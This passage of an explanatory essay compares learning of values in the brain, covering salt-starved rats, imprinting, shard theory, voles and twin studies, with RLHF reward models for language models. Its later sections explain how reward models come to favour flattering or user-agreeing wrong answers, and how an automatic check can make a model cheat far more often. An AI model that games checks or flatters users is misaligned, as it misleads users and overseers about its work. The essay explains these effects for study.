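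Other steps are conjecture. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds of assessors, for reactions such as crying, salivation and goosebumps, but nobody has identified them all. He favoured the amygdala as their location in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), but *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) places them mainly in a wider set of regions around the striatum. Even the innate spider detector is uncertain. People may instead have an innate tendency to pay attention to spider-like shapes, which would make a fear of spiders easier to learn.

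### Imprinting in chicks

A newly hatched chick soon follows its mother and prefers her to other hens, although its genes can't specify what she looks like. Through a process called filial imprinting, it learns to follow a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching, which outside a laboratory is usually its mother. In experiments, chicks will imprint on a red box, and in the 1930s goslings imprinted on the zoologist Konrad Lorenz and followed him around.

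Chicks also have an innate preference that makes them more likely to imprint on the right object. In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks reared in the dark preferred a stuffed hen to one whose parts were jumbled up. The chicks were responding to the head and neck region, and the preference was crude, since a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat attracted them about as well. In 2010 Orsola Rosa-Salva and colleagues reported that chicks that had never seen a face also preferred simple face-like patterns.

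The innate preference and the learned one depend on partly different brain regions. Horn and Brian McCabe reported in 1984 that damage to one part of the forebrain largely removed chicks' learned preference for a red box but had much less effect on chicks trained with a stuffed hen. Johnson later drew on this work when he and Morton proposed their theory of newborns' interest in faces.

A simple template can therefore lead to attachment to a particular individual. This doesn't contradict Turner, because the template responds to something the chick sees. It also doesn't test the later steps of Byrnes's theory, because the chick's mother is in front of it. Testing whether an expectation can produce reward requires an animal that wants something it has never enjoyed.

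### A repellent cue that became attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, created such a case with 12 rats. Sometimes a metal lever slid out of the chamber wall along with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another lever, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. Nothing the rats did to the levers affected what they received.

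After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. Laboratory animals almost never experience this state because their food contains plenty of salt (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*). The next day, the rats saw the levers again but received no salt or sugar. As soon as the salt lever first appeared, they approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

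The rats didn't taste the salt solution again until later that day, and this time they mostly reacted as they would to something pleasant. After several days with normal salt levels, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test.

A model that learns only from past reward doesn't predict this. Suppose the lever has a value *V* that starts at 0 and changes after each squirt by α(*r* − *V*), where the salt has a reward *r* of −1 and α is 0.1. After 50 squirts, *V* is about −0.99. The injection doesn't change *V*, because the rat hasn't received any new reward. If salt now had a reward of +1, the rat would need to taste it seven times before *V* rose above zero, and these rats hadn't tasted it since the injection. Making *V* depend on the state of the body doesn't help by itself, because the rats had no experience of the lever during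 a salt shortage.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) concludes that the rats had learned both what the lever predicted and how bad it was. A stored value of −1 could stand for either salt or an electric shock, so a salt shortage gives no reason to change it. But if the lever makes the rat expect a salty taste, its brain can evaluate that taste by what the body needs now. This also explains why only the salt lever became more attractive.

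The rats still needed some basis for treating intense saltiness as good. Byrnes proposes an innate rule in the steering subsystem that makes an expected salty taste rewarding when the body is short of salt. On this account, a thought assessor predicts the taste whenever the lever appears, before and after the injection, and only the steering subsystem's response to that prediction changes. This rule would be useful because an animal that had to learn by trial and error that salt cures a salt shortage might die before learning it.

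Robinson and Berridge describe the change with the model by Zhang and colleagues, in which the lever's motivational value is

*r* + log κ + γ*V*(*s′*)

Here *r* is the learned value of the outcome, γ*V*(*s′*) is the discounted value of what comes afterwards, and κ represents the current state of the body and brain. If *r* is −1 and nothing comes afterwards, the lever's value is −1 when κ is 1 and about +1 when κ is 7.4. This describes the reversal only if κ rises for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. That requires the brain to connect the lever with salt, which the equation does not explain.

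According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue motivates an animal more strongly when its body needs what the cue predicts. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) expresses bodily need as a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its normal state. Such a function can make salt rewarding when the body is short of it, but the rat still has to expect salt before it will approach the lever.

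Some forms of reinforcement learning could also explain the result. Byrnes's 2020 essay rules out systems that learn about reward only from past rewards, such as the game-playing program MuZero. But AlphaZero has the rules of the game and can use them to evaluate moves it hasn't tried. Similarly, a rat that could apply its reward function to imagined events could work out that salt would now be good. Byrnes doubts that brains can do this, because the reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and large circuits that the brain can't run on imaginary input.

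Commenters pointed out a problem with his own account too. If the thought of salt is rewarding, a rat could sit still and imagine salt all day. He then proposed that reward depends on changes in the rat's expectation of salt. If the expectation rises from 0 to 0.3 and then returns to 0, the rat gains 0.3 and then loses it, so imagining salt brings no net reward.

The brain mechanism is also unclear. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dopamine, increased most when the lever appeared while the rats were short of salt. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite.

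The behaviour was striking and nearly uniform, so the small number of rats isn't a serious concern. Robinson and Berridge mention that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive. Byrnes adds that the rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point and enjoyed salty food then. If so, they could have generalised from that experience without any innate rule about expected salt. He considers this less likely but worth testing.

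### When the body's needs don't reach the plan

Rats don't always adjust to a new need so quickly. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that Byrnes discusses, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. In a later test, when the rats were thirsty, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever.

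Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt lever stayed in view for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever retracted. To get sugar water, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He suggests that assessors for particular reactions, such as salivation, mostly predict what is about to happen. The assessor for overall valence predicts much further ahead, but it relies on past experience. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but didn't open the flap.

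Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited in the evening. The next morning he went to find more watermelon and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes used this story to illustrate how short-range the assessors are, but in January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy at the idea of it, so more distant prospects must trigger some human reactions. This matters for values such as friendship, which affect plans over months or years.

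### Shard theory

Shard theory puts less weight on innate circuits that respond to thoughts. Pope and Turner, who presented it in 2022, share Byrnes's assumptions that the cortex starts out largely random and that the innate reward system is fairly simple. In their account, a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Repeated rewards produce shards, which are tendencies that become active in situations like those where they formed.

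The main example is a young child who likes juice. At first, the taste of sugar strengthens a simple tendency to reach for juice when it is in view. As the child learns more about the world, the same tendency begins to influence plans, such as going into the next room to get juice. The child now values juice, although the innate reward responded only to sugar.

What a reward can teach a child depends on which concepts she has when it arrives. Suppose a toddler often gets hugs from her grandmother. If she can already tell her grandmother apart from other adults, the hugs may teach her to seek out her grandmother. If she can't, they may teach her to approach adults in general. So two children with the same reward function and the same hugs could develop different values because they learned to recognise people at different ages.

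The theory also explains why people's values can seem inconsistent. Someone who would ruin a suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond may ignore a letter asking for money to save a child abroad. Unlike the letter, the child in the pond resembles the situations in which the person learned to help. Similarly, the child in the juice example values juice rather than reward itself, because the child had no concept of a reward circuit when the value formed.

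In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem evaluates thoughts throughout life and can give an old concept a new value as soon as the body's needs change. All the predictions feed into one valence signal, whereas in Turner and Pope's shard theory many separate tendencies compete to influence a plan. Shard theory also relies much more on what past rewards have strengthened. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that this leaves too little room for genetic influences on adult traits.

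Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats behaved as shard theory would predict, because their choices reflected the situations in which they had received rewards. The salt-starved rats are harder to explain with shard theory, because they approached the salt lever even though past experience had strengthened only their tendency to avoid it. A supporter of shard theory could reply that the rats generalised from mildly salty food, or that the expectation of salt was itself rewarding during the shortage. The second reply would accept the central part of Byrnes's theory.

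For bodily needs like salt, the evidence favours an innate system that can respond to learned expectations. Byrnes extends the idea to social feelings, such as the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on those. Researchers would have to switch on a person's need for approval for the first time in adulthood, after the person had learned what approval is.

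## Learned value functions compared with reward models

The reward model in RLHF solves a problem much like the one that thought assessors solve in Byrnes's theory. Nobody can write a program that detects a helpful answer, so the reward model has to learn to predict how people would judge an answer.

### How a reward model works

A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, often one that has also had some fine-tuning. The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal activity into a probability for each token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the researchers replaced this layer with one that outputs a single number. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) expresses the score as

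*r*(*x*, *y*) = φ · *e*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *e* is the list of numbers that represents them inside the network, and φ contains one weight for each of those numbers.

The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label that says which is better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to learn from them, the Bradley–Terry model:

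P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Training reduces the loss, −ln σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), which is small when the model gives the better answer a much higher score.

Suppose someone asks how to comfort a friend whose dog has died. A reward model gives 1.2 to answer A, which suggests phoning the friend, and 0.4 to answer B, which lists the life expectancy of various breeds. The difference of 0.8 means the model gives A a 69 per cent chance of being preferred. If the human judge prefers A, the loss is 0.37. A training step that moves each score by the model's error, 0.31, raises A to 1.51 and lowers B to 0.09, and A's chance rises to 81 per cent. If the judge prefers B, the loss is 1.17, the scores move by 0.69 in the other direction, and A's chance drops to 36 per cent. As with a reward prediction error, a surprising judgement changes the scores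 more than an expected one.

Real training adjusts an answer's score by changing the network's weights, which also changes the scores of other answers. Which of those scores change most depends on which answers the network already represents as similar.

By 2025 developers had several other sources of reward. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes human feedback from automated feedback, and trained reward models from rewards that come directly from the source. Even the labels used to train a reward model may come from another language model. In *RLBFF* (2025), a model judges whether an answer satisfies a written principle, and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". If the model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to "Yes" and 20 per cent to "No", the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. A version that reasons before it judges is roughly 100 times slower.

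RLVR checks answers automatically, without a judge. According to Patel, when an answer passes, training makes every token the model wrote to reach it more likely.

### Money, praise and hunger

Like a reward model, the brain's value function assigns learned scores, but it learns them from later rewards. For example, no innate circuit can recognise a banknote, so people come to value money through what it brings them. Psychologists call money a secondary reward for this reason, and temporal difference learning shows how this could happen.

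Suppose a child repeatedly swaps coins for sweets, each with an innate reward of 1, and the learned value of having a coin moves halfway towards 1 each time. That value starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three purchases. If the child then unexpectedly gets a coin for tidying a room, the innate reward is 0 but the prediction error is 0.875 (taking γ as 1), so the child can learn to tidy up from getting the coin. If the shops stop accepting coins, the learned value halves with each failed purchase.

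Praise can work the same way when it leads to treats or privileges. It is a less clear case than money because people may also innately like a smile or a warm voice.

The value of the sweet itself changes with the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as its distance from an ideal internal state:

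*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ** − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

Here *hᵢ* is the current level of a variable such as blood sugar or temperature, and *hᵢ** is its ideal level. The reward from an outcome is how much it reduces the drive, or *D* before minus *D* after. To match how animals behave, *n* > *m* > 1 must hold.

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a snack that raises blood sugar by one unit is worth 7 to an animal four units below its ideal level, because the drive falls from 16 to 9. The same snack is worth 1 to an animal one unit below. It is worth −1 to an animal already at its ideal level, because it pushes blood sugar too high. The reward also depends on other needs. An animal two units short of sugar gets a reward of 3 from the snack if it isn't thirsty, but only about 0.8 if it is also three units short of water.

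Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the ideal state over time, if it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the gains and losses along the way cancel out and the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so nearly starving in between would not lower it.

The theory also covers needs that haven't arisen yet. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated animals that learned from drive reduction acquired the same response.

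*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's needs. All of this work concerns variables that have an ideal level, and it is hard to say what that level would be for friendship or money.

### Five points of comparison

| | Value function in the brain | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What supplies the concepts? | The cortex, which goes on learning while rewards arrive | A pretrained network, which learned most of its concepts before it saw any comparisons |
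| What supplies the ground truth? | Innate reactions, such as those to taste and pain | Judgements by people or other models |
| Does the scorer keep learning? | Yes, throughout life | Usually not while it is training a language model |
| What does it do? | Predicts rewards still to come | Supplies the reward |
| What corrects it? | The reward that actually arrives | New comparisons, or developers who notice a mistake |

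The fourth difference is the easiest to miss, because reward models and value functions both produce scores. A reward model corresponds to *r* in the formula for the reward prediction error, not to *V*. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that reward models provide the basis for computing value functions. InstructGPT's training used a separate value function alongside the reward model, and that value function is the closer counterpart of the brain's *V*. Marblestone told Patel that it was "kind of crazy" for language models to do without value functions. The simple method that Patel described does lack one, but some RL on language models uses one.

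This difference in role affects how mistakes get corrected. A child who expects ice cream and finds the shop closed corrects their estimate. But if a reward model wrongly gives 5 points to a flattering answer, the language model still receives 5 points. Its value function learns to predict 5, the prediction error falls to 0, and nothing in the training reveals the mistake. The reward model also gives the ten-thousandth flattering answer the same score as the first, whereas a snack loses its appeal after a large meal.

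*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each model gave the correct answer its highest score. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Removing one direction from a model's internal activity reduced some simpler biases, such as a dislike of hedged answers. This didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

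Developers can penalise the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour, which limits how far it pursues a mistaken score.

Innate rewards can be wrong too. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that before food is digested, the brain estimates its effect on the body from its taste. Food that tastes more nourishing than it is can then lead to overeating, which may continue for years. So innate rewards correct the value function, but they aren't always good for the person.

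### Value biases from the pretrained model

A reward model that gets its concepts from pretraining (first row of the table) may also get some of its preferences there, which is another way it could go wrong.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Half of the 54 prompts asked for the best thing in the world in one word, and half asked for the worst. The study compared how the reward models ranked words about agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and words about communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

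For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern was reversed. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). On average, both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with five versus none for Gemma and 3.67 versus 2.33 for Llama.

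Different developers had trained these models on different data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the source of the split and found it in the word probabilities of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. They also trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned versions, using identical data and settings. The gap between these reward models was widest at the start, narrowed, and stabilised about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons.

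More data helped, but in these experiments it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. Each label carries at most one bit, so 100,000 labels hold at most about 12 kilobytes of information about human preferences, compared with trillions of tokens of pretraining. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two did not close after 100,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training can't readily overcome biases from pretraining, and their Qwen result supports this better than their comparison of Llama with Gemma does.

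The experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and training the whole network might have removed more of the bias. One-word answers are also weak evidence about values.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in language models trained on preference data. They studied eight models, one for each combination of two starting models (Llama and Qwen), two sets of preference data and two training algorithms. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight its answers gave to being informative and to being kind. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The preference data shifted both starting models but mostly didn't make them alike.

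Fein and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for single models. However, text by those models is common in preference data, so a reward model could have learned the bias there rather than in pretraining.

### When the prior acts through the reward

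These results complicate the question of whether a small amount of RL can displace what pretraining taught. Pretraining sets the language model's odds before RL, and it also affects the reward. If part of the difference in reward comes from the labels and part from the reward model's own pretraining, the formula for RL with a penalty becomes

odds after RL = odds before RL × exp((difference from labels + inherited difference) / β)

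Suppose a language model chooses "love" over "freedom" by 4 to 1, the human judges have no preference, and the reward model has inherited a one-point bias toward "love". With β at 0.5, training raises the odds to about 30 to 1. Anyone who compared only the language model before and after training would conclude that the reward had changed it greatly, although none of the change came from the human judges.

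A stronger penalty keeps the language model closer to its own pretrained probabilities, so pretraining still has influence. A weaker penalty gives more influence to whatever the reward model inherited. Malik and colleagues found that RL can work much less well when the two networks come from different model families, so developers have a practical reason to build both on the same one. The same pretrained bias may then enter through both networks.

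If the model being trained and the reward model come from different families, RL may replace the first model's prior with the reward model's. A result from Murthy and colleagues may be an example. With an algorithm that used a reward model, all four combinations of starting model and data ended up projecting a similar balance of information and kindness, about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is purely informative. With direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a reward model, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama lower. The reward model was ArmoRM, which Christian and colleagues list as Llama-based, so Llama's prior may have reached Qwen through the reward. ArmoRM's training data could equally explain the result.

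Learned concepts affect reward in people too, since a person has to understand an email before it can upset them. But innate reactions to pain or sweetness don't depend on what the cortex has learned, so the brain has a source of correction that a reward model lacks.

### Why an automatic check is different

An automatic check doesn't depend on a pretrained network. One task in RewardBench 2 requires an answer without the letter "u", which a short program can check. The program gives a kind answer and a cruel one the same reward if neither contains a "u". With this kind of reward, pretraining affects training only through the answers that the language model is likely to try.

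With a very small β, the formula removes nearly all failing answers and leaves the passing ones in their original proportions. If polite answers pass 50 per cent of the time and blunt ones 60 per cent, the odds of bluntness rise by a factor of 1.2. If honest attempts at a hard task pass once in 100 tries and cheating always passes, the odds of cheating rise a hundredfold. A model that cheated 1 per cent of the time would then cheat about half the time on that task. The check does not measure politeness or honesty, but it can still change both if they affect the chance of passing.

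Automatic checks still reflect human preferences because people choose the tasks and write the tests. The pretrained prior can also influence a check if a language model writes the tests or decides whether an answer matches the correct one. Anyone can read the written principles in *RLBFF*, but the model that applies them learned what words such as "respectful" mean from its pretraining text.

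## What happens when the innate reward system differs

If innate rewards strongly influence what people want, individuals with different reward systems should want different things even after similar experiences. Researchers have tested this with wolf puppies that live among people, voles with an added gene and patients whose medicine acts on dopamine. None of these cases changes the reward system alone, because genes and drugs also affect perception and learning. An animal may behave differently because it notices other things or remembers them for longer. The innate system also helps determine what an animal experiences, so two animals in the same room may soon have different experiences.

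### Wolves and apes in human company

*Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, all between 5 and 18 weeks old. The dog puppies were more attracted to people, made more eye contact and were better at following human gestures. When a person indicated which of two bowls hid food, 17 of 31 dog puppies consistently chose correctly, while none of 26 wolf puppies did better than chance.

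Upbringing can't explain the difference, because the wolves had much more human contact than the dogs, as *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* points out. A general difference in ability is also an unlikely explanation, because Salomons and colleagues found that the two species did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, and were equally attracted to familiar objects.

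It is harder to say whether dogs are born better at reading gestures or only more interested in people. A puppy that enjoys human company looks at people more and so gets more practice. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi et al., 2009) found that hand-reared wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact and struggled more with the person holding them. Wolf pups also bit that person more. But adult wolves that were used to people followed pointing about as well as dogs did, which suggests that much of the early difference is in willingness rather than ability.

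Domestication may have changed whom dogs are drawn to more than how sociable they are. In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, Range and Virányi (2015) ask whether it made dogs more cooperative or only readier to accept humans as partners. *Wolves, but not dogs, are prosocial in a touch screen task* reports an experiment at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, which raises both species in the same way. Nine wolves and six dogs had a chance to provide food for a pack member, and only the wolves did so. The result fits a change in whom dogs are drawn to, but it is tentative because the study included so few animals.

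Apes raised in human homes are a more extreme case. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and for nine months treated her much like their ten-month-old son, Donald. Gua wore clothes, ate with a spoon and became very attached to Winthrop. At first she responded to more spoken phrases than Donald, but he overtook her, and she never learned to talk. Donald started to copy her food barks. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising another chimpanzee, Viki, who learned to say only about four words despite years of training. Yet when Viki sorted photographs into people and animals, she put her own picture with the people.

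A human upbringing had a large effect on whom these apes were attached to, but they still differed from human children. We can't attribute the remaining difference to reward, because a chimpanzee has a brain about a third the size of ours and poor control of its voice, so an ape that wanted to talk as much as a child does might still fail. Each study also involved only one ape.

### Williams syndrome

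Smaller genetic differences leave fewer possible explanations for a difference in behavior. *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?* reports that people with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of around 30 genes on chromosome 7. Many of them approach strangers eagerly from early childhood, which researchers call hypersociability.

The syndrome may also affect which attitudes children pick up from their culture. In 2010 Andreia Santos and colleagues compared 20 white children who had Williams syndrome with 20 who did not. They told the children short stories about good or bad behaviour and asked which of two pictured people each story was about. The comparison group favoured light-skinned people over dark-skinned ones. The children with Williams syndrome showed no clear racial bias, although they had the usual stereotypes about boys and girls. Santos and colleagues suggested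 that racial bias depends partly on social fear, which these children seem to lack.

However, Williams syndrome also causes intellectual disability and difficulty with spatial tasks, so a child might approach a stranger because they don't recognise the risk. Evidence from people with unusual deletions makes this explanation less likely. *The sociability spectrum*, a 2020 review, describes patients who have lost the other genes but kept both copies of *GTF2I*. They have the spatial difficulties and the typical facial features, but not the hypersociability. Such patients are rare, however. *GTF2I* also helps control other genes, so its loss could affect much more than reward.

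A comparison of dogs from 85 breeds with 92 grey wolves found one of the largest genetic differences in the same region of DNA. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues studied 18 dogs and 10 captive wolves that were used to people. They found that changes in *GTF2I* and a neighbouring gene, *GTF2IRD1*, were associated with how strongly the animals sought human contact.

It is striking that the same genes appear in both humans and dogs, but the dog study was small, and dogs differ from wolves in many other genes. *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, discusses another candidate gene in the region, *GALNT17*. Tandon, Kubinyi, vonHoldt and colleagues (2024) also caution, in *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state*, that one gene can affect many traits and that many genes contribute to social behaviour.

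### Single receptors in voles

Researchers can change one gene in voles and keep everything else the same. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while the closely related meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. Vasopressin is a hormone that also carries signals between neurons. Prairie voles have many receptors for it in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, and meadow voles have few there.

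In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to add the prairie vole's receptor gene to this area in 11 adult male meadow voles. These males then had about three times as many receptors there as the controls, similar to the level in prairie voles. Each male spent 24 hours with a female, then had a three-hour test in which he could sit beside her or an unfamiliar female.

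All 11 males spent more time beside their partner. If each had been equally likely to prefer either female, this would happen about once in 2,000 experiments. Of the 20 controls, 12 preferred their partner, which is close to chance. When the researchers gave the males a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor before pairing them again, the preference disappeared, as it does in prairie voles.

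So a small change to an adult brain can produce a new preference by using an existing reward circuit. Such a change would require very little extra information in the genome. The change also affected some social behaviours much more than others. The treated males approached pups sooner but didn't retrieve them faster or spend more time in contact with them.

The main alternative explanation is that the treated voles preferred their partner because they remembered her better, not because her company was more rewarding. Vasopressin receptors help rodents recognise individuals, and Lim and colleagues mention that rats with extra receptors remember other rats for longer. Lim and colleagues think recognition and reward work together, so that the male comes to associate the reward of sex with one female's smell.

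The experiment also doesn't show that this gene explains why some species form pairs. Lim and colleagues suggested that a repetitive stretch of DNA beside the gene, which prairie voles have and meadow voles almost entirely lack, could have allowed pairing to evolve quickly. But in 2006 Sabine Fink, Laurent Excoffier and Gerald Heckel reported that many promiscuous vole species also have this stretch.

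Research on a related hormone, oxytocin, gives a reason not to read too much into any single receptor. In earlier experiments, summarised in *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, oxytocin infusions made female prairie voles prefer a partner, and a drug blocking the hormone's receptor prevented this. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, therefore expected voles without the receptor to have trouble bonding. They bred three lines of such voles, housed each animal with a mate for seven days, and tested whether it preferred that partner. Both groups, 106 voles without the receptor and 106 normal ones, preferred their partners. Parents without the receptor also cared for their pups, although the mothers raised fewer and lighter ones.

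Berendzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor may also act on other receptors, or a brain that develops without the receptor may compensate by relying on other signals. The researchers found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they couldn't rule out subtler compensation. The second explanation matters for all the genetic cases here, because an animal with an unusual gene from conception has a brain that developed with that gene, whereas Lim's voles had normal brains until adulthood.

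Later studies found that the missing receptor does make a difference, though a smaller one. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, found that normal females preferred their partner after 6 hours together and normal males after 5 days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at these times, but did after a day (females) or a week (males). Even after bonding, females without it were friendlier than normal females to unfamiliar males. Voles without the receptor also formed same-sex friendships more slowly, and these were less stable, according to a study described in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*.

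Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward circuitry. On first meeting a male, females without the receptor investigated him less and had a weaker neural response when they sniffed his hindquarters, but their responses to other kinds of contact were normal. The receptor may therefore affect how a female processes a male's scent, and not only how rewarding she finds him. Males without the receptor, by contrast, were more interested in new females and less aggressive towards them.

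### Dopamine drugs in adults

Doctors have unintentionally run a similar experiment on people. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. A 2010 study by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Among those taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of four problems (compulsive gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour or binge eating), compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Compulsive buying affected 5.7 per cent of all patients and gambling 5.0 per cent.

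The study compared patients at one point in time, and doctors hadn't assigned the drugs at random. Younger patients, for example, are more likely both to take agonists and to have these problems. The difference remained after Weintraub and colleagues adjusted for age and other factors. The disease can't be the whole explanation, because people who take the same drugs for restless legs syndrome can develop the same compulsions.

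But an agonist may change learning without changing what a person finds rewarding. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, and that patients off it did the reverse. Suppose a slot machine gives a player 1 point 40 per cent of the time and takes 1 point away 60 per cent of the time. Someone who learns equally from wins and losses will eventually value a turn at −0.2. If a drug halves how much they learn from losses, the learned value settles at about +0.14 and they keep playing, even though the rewards are the same. A stronger reward for winning could produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the drug changed learning or reward.

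It's also doubtful that these patients acquire new values. Many are ashamed of their gambling and hide it from their families, which suggests that they still care about the harm it does. The urges also tend to fade when patients stop the drug or reduce the dose, which we wouldn't expect of a value. In 2008 Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues followed up 12 patients who had stopped their agonist or greatly reduced the dose, and 10 no longer met the criteria for a compulsive disorder.

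A lasting change in reward could still alter values. An agonist acts for a few years on an adult who already has a family, habits and commitments, and it seems to strengthen existing temptations rather than add a new kind of reward. No innate circuit responds to roulette, so even these compulsions depend on what the patient has already learned to enjoy.

### The heritability of values

Most people's reward systems differ much less than those of a wolf and a dog. Twin studies look for the effects of these ordinary genetic differences. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation between people. Researchers measure how similar each kind of twin is and estimate heritability as

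*h*² = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*_f)

where *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*_f the correlation between fraternal twins. Suppose twins rate how important tradition is to them, and the correlations are 0.45 and 0.25. Heritability is then 0.40, so genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The shared family environment accounts for 0.45 − 0.40, or 5 per cent. The remaining 55 per cent comes from experiences the twins don't share and from errors of measurement.

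In a 2020 review of twin studies of values, Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam concluded that genes contribute moderately, that experiences the twins don't share also matter a good deal, and that the shared family environment usually matters little. Values resemble other traits in this respect. In a 2015 analysis covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, Tinca Polderman and colleagues found an average heritability of 49 per cent.

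The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If they do, the estimate is too high. Most of these studies also rely on questionnaires, which measure what people say about their values rather than what they would give up for them.

Even a perfect heritability estimate wouldn't measure how much of a trait the genome specifies. Genes build five fingers on each hand, but most differences in finger number come from accidents, so its heritability is low. Conversely, genes don't contain the rules of basketball, but playing it is probably heritable, largely because tall people are more likely to take it up.

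### Miller's objection to shard theory

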